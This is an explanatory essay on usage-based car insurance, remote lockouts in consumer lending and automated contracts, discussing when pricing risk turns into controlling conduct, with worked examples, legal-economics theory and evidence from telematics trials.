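# From Pricing Risk to Controlling Conduct: Usage-Based Insurance, Lending Kill Switches and Automated Contracts

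## What separates charging for a risk from controlling conduct?

In an automated contract, software monitors and carries out some of the terms without a court or a human acting first. Insurers and lenders both write such contracts. In usage-based insurance, the price depends on measured use or conduct, such as miles driven or hard braking. In some loans for cars, phones and home solar systems, the lender can impose a lockout, remotely disabling some or all functions of a product the borrower still has. Insurers used to respond to risky conduct mostly by raising the price, and lenders responded to missed payments with a fee and then a slow legal claim. Sensors and remote switches now let both watch conduct as it happens, and let lenders stop some of it.

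A borrower misses a $400 car instalment due on the first of the month. The lender's older response is to charge a late fee of perhaps $25 and, if the arrears grow, to sue or send someone to collect the car. In the meantime, the borrower can still drive to work. A lender with a starter interrupt device can instead prevent the engine from starting a few days after the due date.

Suppose a North Carolina court convicts a driver of going 43 miles per hour in a 35 zone. Under the North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Safe Driver Incentive Plan*, the conviction adds one insurance point, which raises her premium by a set percentage. Insurers count points from the previous three years. A speed limiter would have kept her from reaching 43. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the driver held the accelerator to the floor.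 An alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 miles per hour on one street and 45 on another. Since July 1, 2026, Virginia judges have been able to order these devices for people convicted of driving faster than 100 miles per hour.

### Terms from insurance and credit

A premium is what a customer pays an insurer to take on a risk. If a driver has a 5% chance each year of causing an $8,000 claim, she costs the insurer $400 a year on average, and the premium has to cover that plus overheads. Collateral is property that a lender may take if the borrower does not repay. Default is a failure to meet the terms of the loan, usually by missing payments, and the contract sets how late a payment must be to count as default.

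Insurers and lenders both face moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard means taking less care, or choosing not to repay, because someone else bears the cost. For example, a driver with full theft cover may stop parking in the garage. Adverse selection means that riskier people are more likely than safer ones to accept an offer. If an insurer charges everyone $400, drivers who expect to cost it $200 go elsewhere, and the average cost of those who stay goes up. A driving score, which turns sensor data into a rating, can help with both problems because careful drivers can show that they are careful. A lockout can also help with both, because it gives borrowers who can pay a reason to do so and gives people who never meant to pay less reason to apply.

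Self-help means enforcing one's own claim without first going to court. The traditional example is a repossession agent towing a car away at night. A lockout is also self-help, but it doesn't require an agent or a truck.

Software can charge for a risk or control conduct equally well. CodeX (2021), Stanford University's center for legal informatics, describes a "computable contract" as a program that defines the relevant events and attaches consequences to them through if-then-else rules. Its examples include a loan that goes into default after late payments and a policy that an insurer cancels because the customer broke a condition. The consequence can be anything a computer is able to bring about, so the same form of rule might add $25 to a bill or stop an engine.

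### A ladder of responses

Five responses to risky conduct or missed payment, in order of how much choice they leave to the person, look like this.

| Response | On the road | In credit | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price | The premium rises after a speeding conviction | The lender adds a late fee | Everything, at a cost |
| Condition of cover | Theft cover applies only if the owner keeps an alarm working | The loan requires the borrower to keep the car insured | Everything, but a breach puts the claim or the loan at risk |
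| Loss of cover | The insurer cancels the policy | The lender ends the credit and demands the whole balance | Use the good, without protection and perhaps unlawfully |
| Partial restriction | A limiter holds the car to the posted speed | A locked phone makes only emergency calls | Use some functions |
| Full immobilization | An ignition interlock keeps a drunk driver's engine off | A starter interrupt device keeps a defaulter's engine off | Nothing, until the lock lifts |

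The biggest step on the ladder is from losing cover to partial restriction. Before that step, the insurer or lender changes what a person owes or is owed, and the car runs as before. Licence suspension also leaves the car working, so people can keep driving without permission. In the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1596* (2025), lawmakers cite a figure that more than 70 percent of people with suspended licences do so. The bill, which takes effect in January 2029, lets some of these people drive lawfully in a car that cannot exceed the posted limit.

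A higher rung is not always harsher. A driver who needs to get to work may well prefer a limiter to a suspension, and a doubled premium can cause more hardship than a phone that locks for a weekend.

The line between charging for a risk and controlling conduct is also less sharp in practice than in the table. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, distinguishes speed systems that cap the vehicle at one maximum speed, systems that only warn, and systems that hold the driver to the posted limit or a set amount above it. Nolo's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Laws* adds a type in which the accelerator pushes back, making it harder to speed. This resembles a charge, because the driver can still choose to speed. Washington's limiter is close to a full control, but it must include an override that lets the driver exceed the limit up to three times in a calendar month.

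Most of what insurers do is closer to charging for risk than to controlling conduct, though some writers expect this to change. Infantino (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Automated Quantification in Digital Insurance*, quotes the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's prediction that insurance contracts will give way to machine processes that respond almost immediately to small infractions. Infantino finds the effect of such automation strong in the United States and other common law countries, weaker in China and slowest to arrive in continental Europe. However, a premium that changed every second would still be a price, because the driver could brake hard and pay more.

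### Prices, sanctions and switches

*Prices and Sanctions*, a 1984 article by the legal economist Robert Cooter, gives the standard account of the first half of this distinction. According to a 1985 digest of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, a sanction is a punishment for doing something forbidden, while a price is a payment for doing something the law allows. With a price, a person pays a little more money to get a little more of a good. With a sanction, the cost jumps at the line between permitted and forbidden, so one step over it exposes the person to the full penalty.

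Cooter predicted from the jump that a moderate change in the size of a heavy penalty would affect few people, because most stay well clear of the line, while a change in where the line runs would affect many. With prices, many people are near the point of indifference, so a small change in price alters what they do. He concluded that officials should use sanctions when they know how much of an activity is right but cannot measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but do not know the right amount of the activity.

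Cooter had public officials in mind, and his rule gives an awkward result for private lenders. A lender can compute the cost of a late instalment, including interest, collection work and added risk of loss, almost to the cent, so the rule supports charging a price for lateness. A sanction suits speeding better, because a legislature has a view about the right speed on a street but cannot measure the danger of each fast trip.

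A switch shares features with both of Cooter's instruments, prices and sanctions, but is neither. Like a sanction, it takes effect abruptly at a set line, but it is more extreme because it makes the act impossible past that line. Like a price, it ignores intent, whereas Cooter observed that sanctions usually vary with the offender's state of mind. A starter interrupt device disables the car whether the borrower forgot to pay, refused to pay or missed a payment because of a bank's mistake. The placing of the line matters even more than under a sanction, because people cannot cross it and contest the penalty afterward, as drivers can when a legislature sets a speed limit absurdly low.

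Mark Migotti argues in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost* that penalties are not prices. Some writers doubt the distinction because both attach costs to acts. Migotti accepts that some penalties can easily be made to look just like prices, but he argues that this shared function does not make the two equivalent in practice. If a $25 late fee is the price of ten extra days, the borrower who pays it has done nothing wrong, and it is hard to see what purpose a lockout would serve. If the fee is a penalty for a broken promise, the lender has more room to argue that something further is due.

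### When does control do better?

If an act is worth b to a person and its price is p, she acts when b > p. If p equals h, the harm the act does to others, she acts exactly when b > h, which is when the act does more good than harm. Nobody else needs to know b. A kill switch stops her from acting whatever b is.

Suppose a borrower has missed an instalment. In the next month she would make 99 ordinary trips worth $20 each to her, and one urgent drive to hospital with a sick child, worth $2,000. Each trip would cost the lender $30 through wear on the car and the chance that it crashes or disappears.

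If the borrower has to pay $30 a trip, she skips the ordinary trips but still drives to the hospital, for a net gain of $2,000 − $30 = $1,970. If the lender locks the car, she makes no trips and the gain is zero, so locking the car loses $1,970 compared with charging per trip.

Now suppose she has no money and the lender cannot collect the charge. The price is in effect zero, so she makes all 100 trips. They are worth 99 × $20 + $2,000 = $3,980 to her and cost the lender $3,000, for a net gain of $980. The lock yields zero, so even an uncollectable price is better here. If the harm were $60 a trip, it would total $6,000 and the net loss would be $2,020, so the lock would be better. The two are equal at a harm of $39.80 a trip.

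A price that the lender can collect beats the lock at both levels of harm, because the borrower still makes the hospital trip but skips the wasteful ones. The lock does better only when the lender cannot collect the price and the harm is large enough to outweigh the loss of the rare urgent trip. Suppose an override allows three trips a month in the locked car, and the borrower uses two of them for ordinary errands. At $60 of harm a trip, the result is 2,040 − 180 = $1,860, nearly as good as the $1,940 from a price the lender can collect.

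In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), the legal economist Steven Shavell reached the same two conditions from a more general starting point. The law can prevent an act, punish it once it is done, or make someone pay if it causes harm. Prevention becomes attractive when penalties are weak because the offender is hard to catch or has too little money to lose. His example is an act worth 50 to the person who does it, with a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the person pays only when harm occurs, the threat deters him only if he has at least 500 to lose, since 10 percent of 500 is 50. A charge of 100 every time he acts, whether or not harm follows, deters him if he has as little as 50.

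A lawsuit after a crash is a rare, large bill, whereas an insurance surcharge for each instance of dangerous driving is small and certain, and it influences even people who could never pay for the crash. Sensors make these surcharges cheap to administer, so there is often a better price to try before using a kill switch.

Some harms are far larger than any fine the driver could pay. WTOP reports that Patrick Kepp, a police lieutenant in Maryland, lost his legs after a 19-year-old driver already known to the police hit him at 162 miles per hour. Michael Cassidy, a retired Virginia judge, asked what happens on the day the licence suspension ends or the driver has paid off the fine. These are good reasons to control the car, but they don't yet show that speed limiters reduce crashes. Virginia's program is only months old, and Kepp bases his hope on the record of ignition interlocks with drunk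 drivers.

Shavell also considered cost, writing that society could prevent bad driving by seating a police officer next to every driver but that this would be "absurdly expensive". Speed limiters have mostly removed that objection for speeding. Washington will make the driver pay to install and lease the limiter, plus a fee of $21 a month, with relief for people who cannot afford it. Shavell also reasoned that the less the controller can find out about a particular act, the later it should intervene, because the person involved has better information. That still applies to a limiter, which reads the car's speed and the posted limit but not the driver's reason for hurrying.

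A speed limiter blocks the dangerous act itself, whereas a lender who locks a car blocks driving, which is mostly harmless, to obtain payment. For a borrower with $400 in the bank, the lock is really a steep price, which she pays if she needs the car badly enough. A borrower with $40 cannot pay it, however much she needs the car. If w is the money a person can get hold of, the full condition for acting is b > p and w ≥ p. The lock therefore works as a price for people who can pay and as a prohibition for people who cannot, and the second group is the most likely to be in default.

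### Szabo's car

The idea of a car that enforces its own loan predates the devices now in common use. The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed "smart contracts" in *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* (1997), and his shorter essay *The Idea of Smart Contracts* (1997) repeats the main example. He suggested that designers could embed contract terms in hardware and software to make breaking the contract expensive, sometimes prohibitively so. The primitive ancestor of smart contracts was the vending machine, which takes coins and hands over goods at the displayed price without a clerk or a court.

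Szabo designed the car's security in steps. The first is a lock that only the owner's key can open, through an electronic exchange. Because this lock would also keep out the bank's repossession agent, the second step adds a back door for the creditor. It opens only after the borrower has failed to pay for a certain period, when control of the keys returns to the bank, and the final payment closes it permanently. If the contract is a lease, the final payment shuts out the driver instead. Szabo thought this "smart lien" might be much cheaper and more effective than a repo man.

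Another of his essays, *Smart Liens*, explains why a lender would want it. A prudent bank lends no more than the value of its secure collateral plus a cautious allowance for the borrower's reputation. People new to credit have little reputation, so how much they can borrow depends on how firmly the bank can hold the collateral. In a 2006 blog post, *smart contracts expand credit*, Szabo pointed to real cars that worked this way. He described contracts as "ultimately relationships between people" and noted that the process was far more manual than he had pictured in 1994, and that the makers had paid much more attention to how the driver deals with the device.

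Szabo planned for exceptions from the start, calling in his 1997 texts for a protocol that would "account for hardship and operational exceptions". His example is that it would be rude to cut off a car while it is doing 75 on the freeway. That exception is easy to design for, because the car already measures its own speed and the lock can wait until the engine is off. Hardship is more difficult, because the car can't measure it. Szabo also observes in the same article that most contract disputes involve an event that the parties did not foresee or did not write down, and a child falling sick at two in the morning is such an event. His four-step design covers the period of nonpayment and the final payment, but not an emergency trip to the hospital.

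## How does usage-based insurance work, and does it change driving?

Usage-based insurance comes in two main forms. With pay-per-mile insurance, often called pay-as-you-drive, the premium depends on how far the customer drives. With pay-how-you-drive insurance, it also depends on how the customer drives, such as how often they brake hard, speed or pick up their phone. Both rely on telematics, in which a device, a phone or the car itself collects and transmits driving data.

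Pay-per-mile insurance is simpler. An insurer that charges $30 a month plus 6 cents a mile bills $60 for 500 miles and $90 for 1,000. *Synthetic Dataset Generation of Driver Telematics* (Boucher and Valdez, 2021) dates cents-per-mile premiums to at least 1993 and reports that Progressive, a large US insurer, worked with General Motors in the early 2000s to offer discounts linked to monitored driving. Pricing by mileage alone has a weakness. People who drive a lot also gain experience, so risk may not rise in proportion to distance, as Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* Insurers have since moved toward measuring driving style as well. According to Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026), every major US auto insurer now has a usage-based program, and one driver in four opts in.

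### From the sensor to the score

The data can come from three sources. A device can plug into the car's diagnostic port, the socket mechanics use to read fault codes, and collect data from the car's network. A newer car may have built-in sensors and a modem and send the data directly. Otherwise, the customer installs an app that uses her phone's location and motion sensors. Korishchenko, Stankevich and colleagues (2019), in *Usage-Based Vehicle Insurance*, consider fixed devices generally more reliable. A phone, however, can detect when the driver is handling it.

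Software then divides the data into trips. A device in the car can use the ignition to mark the start and end. A phone app has to infer from movement whether its owner is in a car and whether she is driving or is a passenger, and it can get this wrong. *Understanding Usability and User Acceptance of Usage-Based Insurance from Users' View* (Quintero and Benenson, 2020) analysed 186 customer posts about a program run by the insurer Allianz in Germany. In ten of them, customers complained of recordings made when they weren't driving their own cars, for example on a train or a bike.

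Next, the software looks for events within each trip. The devices that Korishchenko and colleagues used send a packet of data whenever acceleration or speed crosses a threshold, which produces several thousand packets per car per day. The researchers counted an acceleration as an event if it reached at least 0.3 g (0.3 times the acceleration due to gravity). At 0.3 g, a car gains about 6.6 miles per hour every second. They sorted events by strength and divided by distance to get a rate per 100 kilometers, so that people don't look worse just because they drive more.

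An event count doesn't record why each event happened. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child in the road gets the same mark as one who brakes hard because they were following too closely.

The last step turns event rates into a score, usually from 0 to 100. The exact formula is often a trade secret. Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, used a scoring system that insurers also use, and told drivers roughly what it took to score 90 on each behavior:

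- fewer than 3 hard brakes per 100 miles
- fewer than 1 rapid acceleration per 100 miles
- less than 15 seconds per hour at 10 mph or more above the limit
- less than 3 minutes of handheld phone use per hour

The phone standard is much looser than the speeding one, which turned out to matter in their trial.

### A premium worked by hand

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, give the general formula for a US car premium. The insurer multiplies a base rate by factors for the driver, the vehicle, the location, the driver's claims and credit record, and the amount of cover, and then adds a loading for overheads and profit. With invented factors, six months of liability cover might cost:

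$200 × 1.10 × 1.00 × 1.20 × 0.95 × 1.25 + $66.50 = $380

That matches the average six-month liability premium in Jin and Vasserman's data. Suppose the customer accepts monitoring and drives 3,000 miles in 100 hours. She brakes hard 240 times, speeds for 240 minutes, handles her phone for 250 minutes and covers 150 miles at night. The scoring table below is also invented.

| Measure | Her figure | 100 points | 75 points | 50 points | 25 points | Weight |
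|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 8 | Under 3 | 3 to under 6 | 6 to under 10 | 10 or more | 30% |
| Minutes speeding per hour | 2.4 | Under 0.5 | 0.5 to under 2 | 2 to under 4 | 4 or more | 30% |
| Minutes handling phone per hour | 2.5 | Under 1 | 1 to under 3 | 3 to under 6 | 6 or more | 20% |
| Share of miles at night | 5% | Under 2% | 2% to under 6% | 6% to under 10% | 10% or more | 20% |

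Her score is 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.2 × 75 = 60. Suppose the insurer takes 25% off the premium for a score of 90 or more, 15% off for 75 to 89, and 7% off for 60 to 74, makes no change for 45 to 59, and adds 10% below 45. She gets 7% off and pays $380 × 0.93 = $353.40, a saving of $26.60.

If the rest of her driving stays the same, she gets the same discount with anywhere from 90 to 299 hard brakes. The 300th brings her rate to 10 per 100 miles, which lowers her score to 52.5, and she loses the $26.60. A price with bands like these has small jumps of the kind Cooter associated with sanctions.

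Customers usually can't work out how much their driving will change their premium. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied told customers which behaviors counted and the average and range of the discounts, but not how driving affected the price. The average renewal discount was about 7%, and some drivers paid more than before. The discount or surcharge also carried over to later renewals, long after the device was removed from the car.

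### Why do monitored drivers have fewer claims?

Monitored customers may file fewer claims than others for three reasons. Careful drivers may be more likely to sign up because they expect a discount, which is self-selection, the reverse of adverse selection. The insurer may use the scores to identify safe customers and offer them better prices, which keeps them from leaving for a competitor. Or people may drive differently because their premium depends on it, which reduces moral hazard. Only this change in driving makes the roads safer, while the other two affect how much each customer pays.

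Jin and Vasserman separated these effects using a large US insurer's records on more than one million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, when the insurer introduced monitoring. New customers who opted in plugged a device into the car for roughly 100 to 150 days. It tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and the insurer sent them feedback during that time. The same people then removed the device and drove without monitoring.

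The researchers measured how much each monitored driver's claims changed after monitoring ended, then subtracted the change over the same period among customers who had declined monitoring. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups, such as growing driving experience.

The average driver filed about 0.05 liability claims every six months, or about one every ten years. Monitored drivers filed 0.009 (23%) fewer claims in the monitored period than they did later. Because the device was in the car for an average of only 142 days of that period, Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the full period would reduce claims by about 30%.

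Controlling for everything the insurer already knew about them, monitored drivers filed 0.014 fewer claims than unmonitored drivers during the first period. Changed driving explains 0.009 of that difference, or 64%, and self-selection explains the rest.

The scores also helped the insurer predict claims. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of drivers filed 60% fewer claims than customers who had declined monitoring, and the worst-scoring fifth filed 40% more. Claims records take years to reveal such differences because most drivers have no recent claims.

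The insurer passed on part of the savings to drivers. Drivers who completed monitoring filed 22% fewer claims in the next period than those who declined. Liability claims cost the insurer an average of $164 per driver every six months, so if costs fall in proportion to the number of claims, each of these drivers saved it about $36. A 7% discount on the average premium gives back about $27 of that.

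The gain across the whole market was small, at about $13 per driver per year, partly because few people took part. The average customer would have paid $93 to avoid monitoring, and only 10 to 20% of new customers completed it. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the paper, attributes two-thirds of the gain to safer driving.

The 30% figure applies to people who volunteered. Those who declined may be less able to change how they drive, so a compulsory program could well achieve less. Jin and Vasserman could not tell whether people responded to the money or to being watched.

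### Other evidence from insurers' customers

Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019) followed more than 100,000 customers of a major US insurer over 32 months. The average driving score of those in the usage-based program rose about 9%, from 62.05 in the first week to 67.87 in week 26. Young drivers improved most, and most of the change came early. Participants braked hard less often but did not drive fewer miles.

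Some of this may have come from people leaving. Cevolini and colleagues note that 15% of participants dropped out in weeks 11 and 12, and suggest that the program kept its best drivers. Suppose 85 of 100 drivers have an average score of 63 and the other 15 average 56. The group's average is just under 62. If the 15 quit, it rises to 63 without anyone driving better.

In 2019, the economists Reimers and Shiller used insurers' public filings to date the arrival of monitoring in each state, which in principle makes it possible to check whether accidents fell afterward. Jin and Vasserman dispute the dates. For the program they studied, the filings suggest a launch up to four years too early, because the insurer was still running trials. Monitoring was also rare, covering an estimated 4% of the market at most in 2014. If 4% of drivers became 30% safer, total claims would fall by about 1.2%, which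 is hard to detect in a state's accident figures.

Cevolini and colleagues, from the University of Bologna and the reinsurer Swiss Re, looked at individuals instead of averages. They had data on 498 new customers of an insurer in western Europe, observed for up to 35 weeks from 2022. The app showed customers their scores and marked risky moments on a map of each trip, but customers got no discount or other reward. Only 212 customers had enough weekly scores to fit a trend. Of these, 30 improved, 42 got worse, and the other 140 showed either no clear trend or a negligible one.

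The test for a clear trend was lenient, so some of the 30 may have improved by chance. Results looked more promising for the weakest drivers. Of the 16 with a clear trend who had started in the lowest quarter, 12 improved. However, the researchers assigned people to quarters by their first week alone, and someone who has an unusually bad first week will tend to do better later without any coaching.

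Most customers opened the app mainly in the first few weeks. This is weak evidence against feedback, but it fits the trials below, which found that information without a reward does little.

### Randomized trials

Randomized trials assign incentives by chance, so careful drivers can't choose to be in the incentive group. Ebert and colleagues recruited drivers across the United States through Facebook and Instagram in early 2024 and recorded their driving with a phone app for six weeks, then randomly assigned 1,449 of them to four groups for 12 weeks.

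The comparison group used the same app as the others and knew it was recording them, but received neither feedback nor a safety bonus. The other three groups received weekly scores and tips and could earn up to $100 for safe driving. Of these, the "standard" group got feedback on all four behaviors at once, as in an ordinary insurance app, and the other two focused on one behavior at a time. Since every group knew it was being recorded, any difference between them comes from the feedback and the money, not from being watched. This answers part of the question that Jin and Vasserman had to leave open.

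Drivers in the standard group did better than the comparison group on three of the four behaviors:

| Behavior | Comparison group | Standard feedback and payment |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Across all three incentive groups, speeding fell by 11 to 13%, hard braking by 16 to 21% and rapid acceleration by 16 to 25%. Focusing on one behavior at a time made no significant difference.

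The trial did not show fewer crashes. About 5% of drivers in each group reported one, and a trial of 1,449 people is far too small to detect a realistic difference. Penn Medicine quotes Ebert's estimate, projected from changes in driving, that enrolling everyone could prevent 300,000 crashes a year.

Trials aimed at phone use have been more successful at reducing it. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) tested five approaches on 2,020 Progressive customers over seven weeks in 2019. At the start, the median driver handled their phone for 216 seconds per hour.

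Weekly messages comparing drivers with similar customers had no significant effect on phone use. Neither did a payment of up to $50 at the end, which the researchers had modelled on ordinary usage-based insurance. Together, the messages and the payment cut phone use by 38 seconds an hour, or about 15%. Splitting the same $50 into weekly amounts, and warning drivers that they would lose the money if they used their phones too much, cut phone use by 56 seconds an hour, or 21%. Doubling the money did not reduce it further. The quarter of drivers who used their phones most did not improve.

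Participants could relabel a trip to say they had been a passenger, and those with money at stake had a reason to do so. The researchers repeated the analysis with the app's original labels and got the same significant results.

A second trial that Ebert led, *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving* (2024), enrolled 1,653 Progressive customers who handled their phones for at least two minutes an hour. One group received a phone mount, tips, weekly goals with game points, and a leaderboard, and cut its phone use by 20.5%. A group that also received money cut its use by 27.6%.

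### Driving for the score

Although payments and feedback can reduce phone use, it did not fall in the 2025 trial. Ebert attributes this to overly generous scoring. The average participant handled a phone for about 6% of driving time and still scored 92.5 out of 100 for phone use. Only 24% of those who received feedback said they had tried to improve their phone use in the first week, compared with 47% for smooth acceleration.

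The drivers worked on the behaviors that could gain them the most points, which is a poor choice for safety. In the research that Ebert and colleagues review, handheld phone use multiplies the odds of a crash by 2 to 12, while rapid acceleration is a weaker predictor of crashes than hard braking.

A driver can also raise her score in ways that make driving more dangerous. Quintero and Benenson analysed 186 customer posts, and in 11 of them customers said the Allianz program provoked dangerous driving. One customer angered other drivers by going 20 km/h on a winding federal highway, hoping for a good rating. In another 39 posts, customers complained of scores that seemed wrong.

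The researchers also interviewed 17 potential customers and one former customer. Some worried that feedback during a trip would distract drivers, or that people who didn't know the scoring rules would try a new driving style on every trip. Others objected to being scored on night driving, because they could not change when they drove without changing how they lived.

This evidence shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. People go to an insurer's help forum when something has gone wrong, and the 17 potential customers were imagining a program they had never used. Trials like Ebert's can't show how common it is either, because they measure the same behaviors as the score. A driver crawling along a highway doesn't brake hard or speed, so the data would show an improvement.

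Insurance claims are a better check because they reflect crashes regardless of cause. Jin and Vasserman found substantially fewer claims during monitoring, so any added danger in that program was smaller than the benefit. The program used a plug-in device, though, and customers chose whether to join.

### Do the gains last?

The studies seem to disagree about what happens afterward:

| Study | During the program | Afterward | Still recording? |
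|---|---|---|---|
| Bolderdijk and colleagues, published 2011 | Young Dutch drivers sped somewhat less | Speeding rose again once payments stopped | Yes |
| Jin and Vasserman, data from 2012–2016 | About 30% fewer claims | The reduction disappeared | No |
| Delgado and colleagues, data from 2019 | Phone use fell 15 to 21% in three groups | No significant reduction over about 40 days | Yes |
| The second Progressive trial, published 2024 | Phone use fell 20.5 to 27.6% in two groups | Reductions held for 25 to 65 days | Yes |
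| Ebert and colleagues, data from 2024 | Speeding, hard braking and rapid acceleration fell | Overall scores held for six weeks | Yes |

The older results are discouraging and the newer ones are better, perhaps partly because of how the programs were designed. The second Progressive trial added goals, a phone mount and competition, which may build habits in a way that a simple payment doesn't.

However, the 2025 result is less solid than its headline. All three incentive groups kept their higher overall safety scores and still spent less time speeding. For hard braking and rapid acceleration, only the group with assigned goals still had a significantly lower rate than the comparison group. The standard group's rates had barely changed since the payments ended, so its gains may well have lasted, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

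A more important difference is that the two encouraging trials kept recording people's driving after the feedback and rewards ended. Ebert's participants still had the app on their phones and got $5 a week to keep it running, and the insurer was still rating drivers in the second Progressive trial. Both trials show that better driving can outlast the feedback and rewards for some weeks while the sensor is on. Jin and Vasserman's drivers had taken the sensor out, and their claims went up.

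An insurer that wants lasting change therefore has a reason to keep monitoring for as long as the policy runs. None of the trials followed drivers for more than about two months after the incentives ended. The *FEEDBACK trial*, whose protocol dates from 2023, aims to fill one gap by testing whether personalized feedback and payments reduce crashes themselves. It will also measure how people drive after the payments stop, but only in weeks 24 to 28.

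## When do insurers dictate conduct instead of pricing it?

An insurer that keeps recording can respond to a bad reading by raising the premium, but it can also demand a change in conduct, refuse to renew the policy or cancel it. Insurers had these powers long before cars had sensors.

### How insurers governed conduct before sensors

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, describes insurers' older methods of influencing conduct. Some of these methods use price. Car insurers, for example, often gave a 20% discount to owners who fitted a LoJack, a transmitter that makes a stolen car easier to recover.

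Some insurance terms are closer to orders than to prices. Property insurers sometimes require buildings to meet stricter standards than the local code. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect how a landfill operator builds the site and disposes of waste. Under most policies, customers must limit the damage after an accident or lose their cover. Exclusions are milder, because an owner whose motor policy excludes racing can still race at her own expense.

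Insurers could rarely see whether customers kept to the terms. An insurer usually accepted the answers on an application and checked them only if the customer made a claim. If it then found a false answer that had affected the price, it could rescind the policy, canceling it from the start, and refuse to pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this as a cheap way to keep applicants honest.

Suppose 1,000 customers promise to keep a car alarm working and 60 of them don't. If 5% of customers claim in a year and the insurer checks only those 50 files, it finds about three broken promises. A sensor on the alarm would reveal all 60 before any theft, and the insurer could warn or cancel any of those customers. The sensor makes the promise work as a rule for everybody, even though its wording hasn't changed.

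### The case for insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can often regulate safety better than agencies and courts, partly because an insurer, unlike an agency, loses money when it misjudges a risk. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer also keeps the savings from every loss it prevents. Competition passes some of those savings on, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers.

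They also argue that regulators issue mandates whereas insurers offer menus. Suppose sprinklers prevent $250 of expected fire damage a year and cost $100 a year in a new house and $400 in an old one. A mandate to install them saves $150 a year in the new house but loses $150 in the old one. If an insurer instead offers a $250 annual discount for sprinklers, only the owner of the new house installs them.

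There is some evidence that pricing conduct makes it safer. Insurers that cover workplace injuries adjust premiums to each employer's record, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. The fall in claims that Jin and Vasserman measured among monitored drivers is consistent with this.

The argument depends on the insurer bearing the harm. Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that an insurer covering only its customer's own injuries has no reason to count the harm the customer does to others. Even a liability insurer pays only up to the policy limit. Texas requires drivers to carry $30,000 of cover per injured person. If a driver with the minimum policy does $500,000 of harm to one person, the insurer pays $30,000. The premium therefore reflects little of the harm from the worst crashes.

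Whether insurers dictate conduct or price it also depends on competition, which *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance* (Swedloff 2020) considers weak. Buyers struggle to judge policies and often choose too little cover or the wrong kind. Swedloff argues that AI can make this worse by letting insurers base prices on how likely a customer is to switch. For example, if two drivers each cost the insurer $400 a year, the one who compares quotes might pay $450 and the one who never does might pay $550. The extra $100 isn't a charge for risk, so driving more carefully won't remove it.

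The sprinkler example works only because the owner of the old house can refuse to install sprinklers. An insurer that cancels every policy on a house without them imposes the same mandate as a regulator would, with the same waste.

### Where a price becomes a command

A surcharge has the same effect as a ban when the driver can't pay it, and so does a lockout when the borrower can't pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue count among the advantages of liability insurance that "some unsafe drivers would be priced out of driving". But a high premium also stops people whose driving does more good than harm, such as a care worker who needs her car to reach patients but can't afford the premium.

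She has little chance of challenging the price itself. When drivers sued the insurer Allstate over its use of phone data, a federal judge in Illinois held that they could not recover an alleged overcharge, because the law treats a regulator-approved rate as reasonable (National Law Review, *MASSIVE WIN FOR PLAINTIFFS*, 2026). She would do better to correct the data. Under US credit-reporting law, an insurer that charges her more because of a consumer report must tell her which agency supplied it, and she can dispute errors with that agency.

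Monitoring can become a condition of cover without any insurer planning it. Suppose three drivers cost their insurer $200, $400 and $600 a year, and each pays the average of $400. The safest accepts a monitoring device to prove it. The other two now cost $500 on average, so the $400 driver accepts one too. Only the $600 driver still refuses, and insurers can treat refusal as evidence of bad driving. This has not happened across the US market, partly because many customers dislike being monitored. In Britain, though, some insurers sell policies to new drivers only if they accept a tracking device, or "black box", in the car.

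Usage-based motor policies often let the insurer cancel after it records extreme speed. A driver who disputes the reading, perhaps because GPS placed her on a nearby road with a lower speed limit, can complain to the insurer. If it rejects the complaint or takes more than eight weeks, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order compensation. Meanwhile she has to find other cover, and new insurers usually ask whether an insurer has ever cancelled her policy.

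Home insurers can now inspect a roof without a visit. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that the insurer CSAA had dropped Cindy Picos, a homeowner in Northern California, because of aerial photographs that it would not let her see. She paid for her own inspection, which found that the roof had ten years left, but CSAA did not reverse its decision. A customer in her position can complain to the state's insurance department, but in practice she has to replace the roof or find another insurer. An owner with a mortgage can't go without cover because the lender requires it.

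Health insurers apply a similar rule to machines for sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The machine blows air through a mask and records when it is used. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for a three-month trial. After that, it pays only if the patient used the machine for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights in a 30-day period of the trial, and a clinician confirms that it is helping.

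A patient who wears the mask for exactly four hours on 21 of 30 nights, or 70 percent, and not at all on the other nine passes with 84 hours. A patient who wears it for three hours and 50 minutes every night fails with 115 hours. Patients who fail can appeal to Medicare's contractor and then to an independent reviewer, or qualify again through a new examination and sleep test. Those with savings can also buy the machine themselves, so the rule puts a price on their noncompliance, but it is closer to a command for patients without savings.

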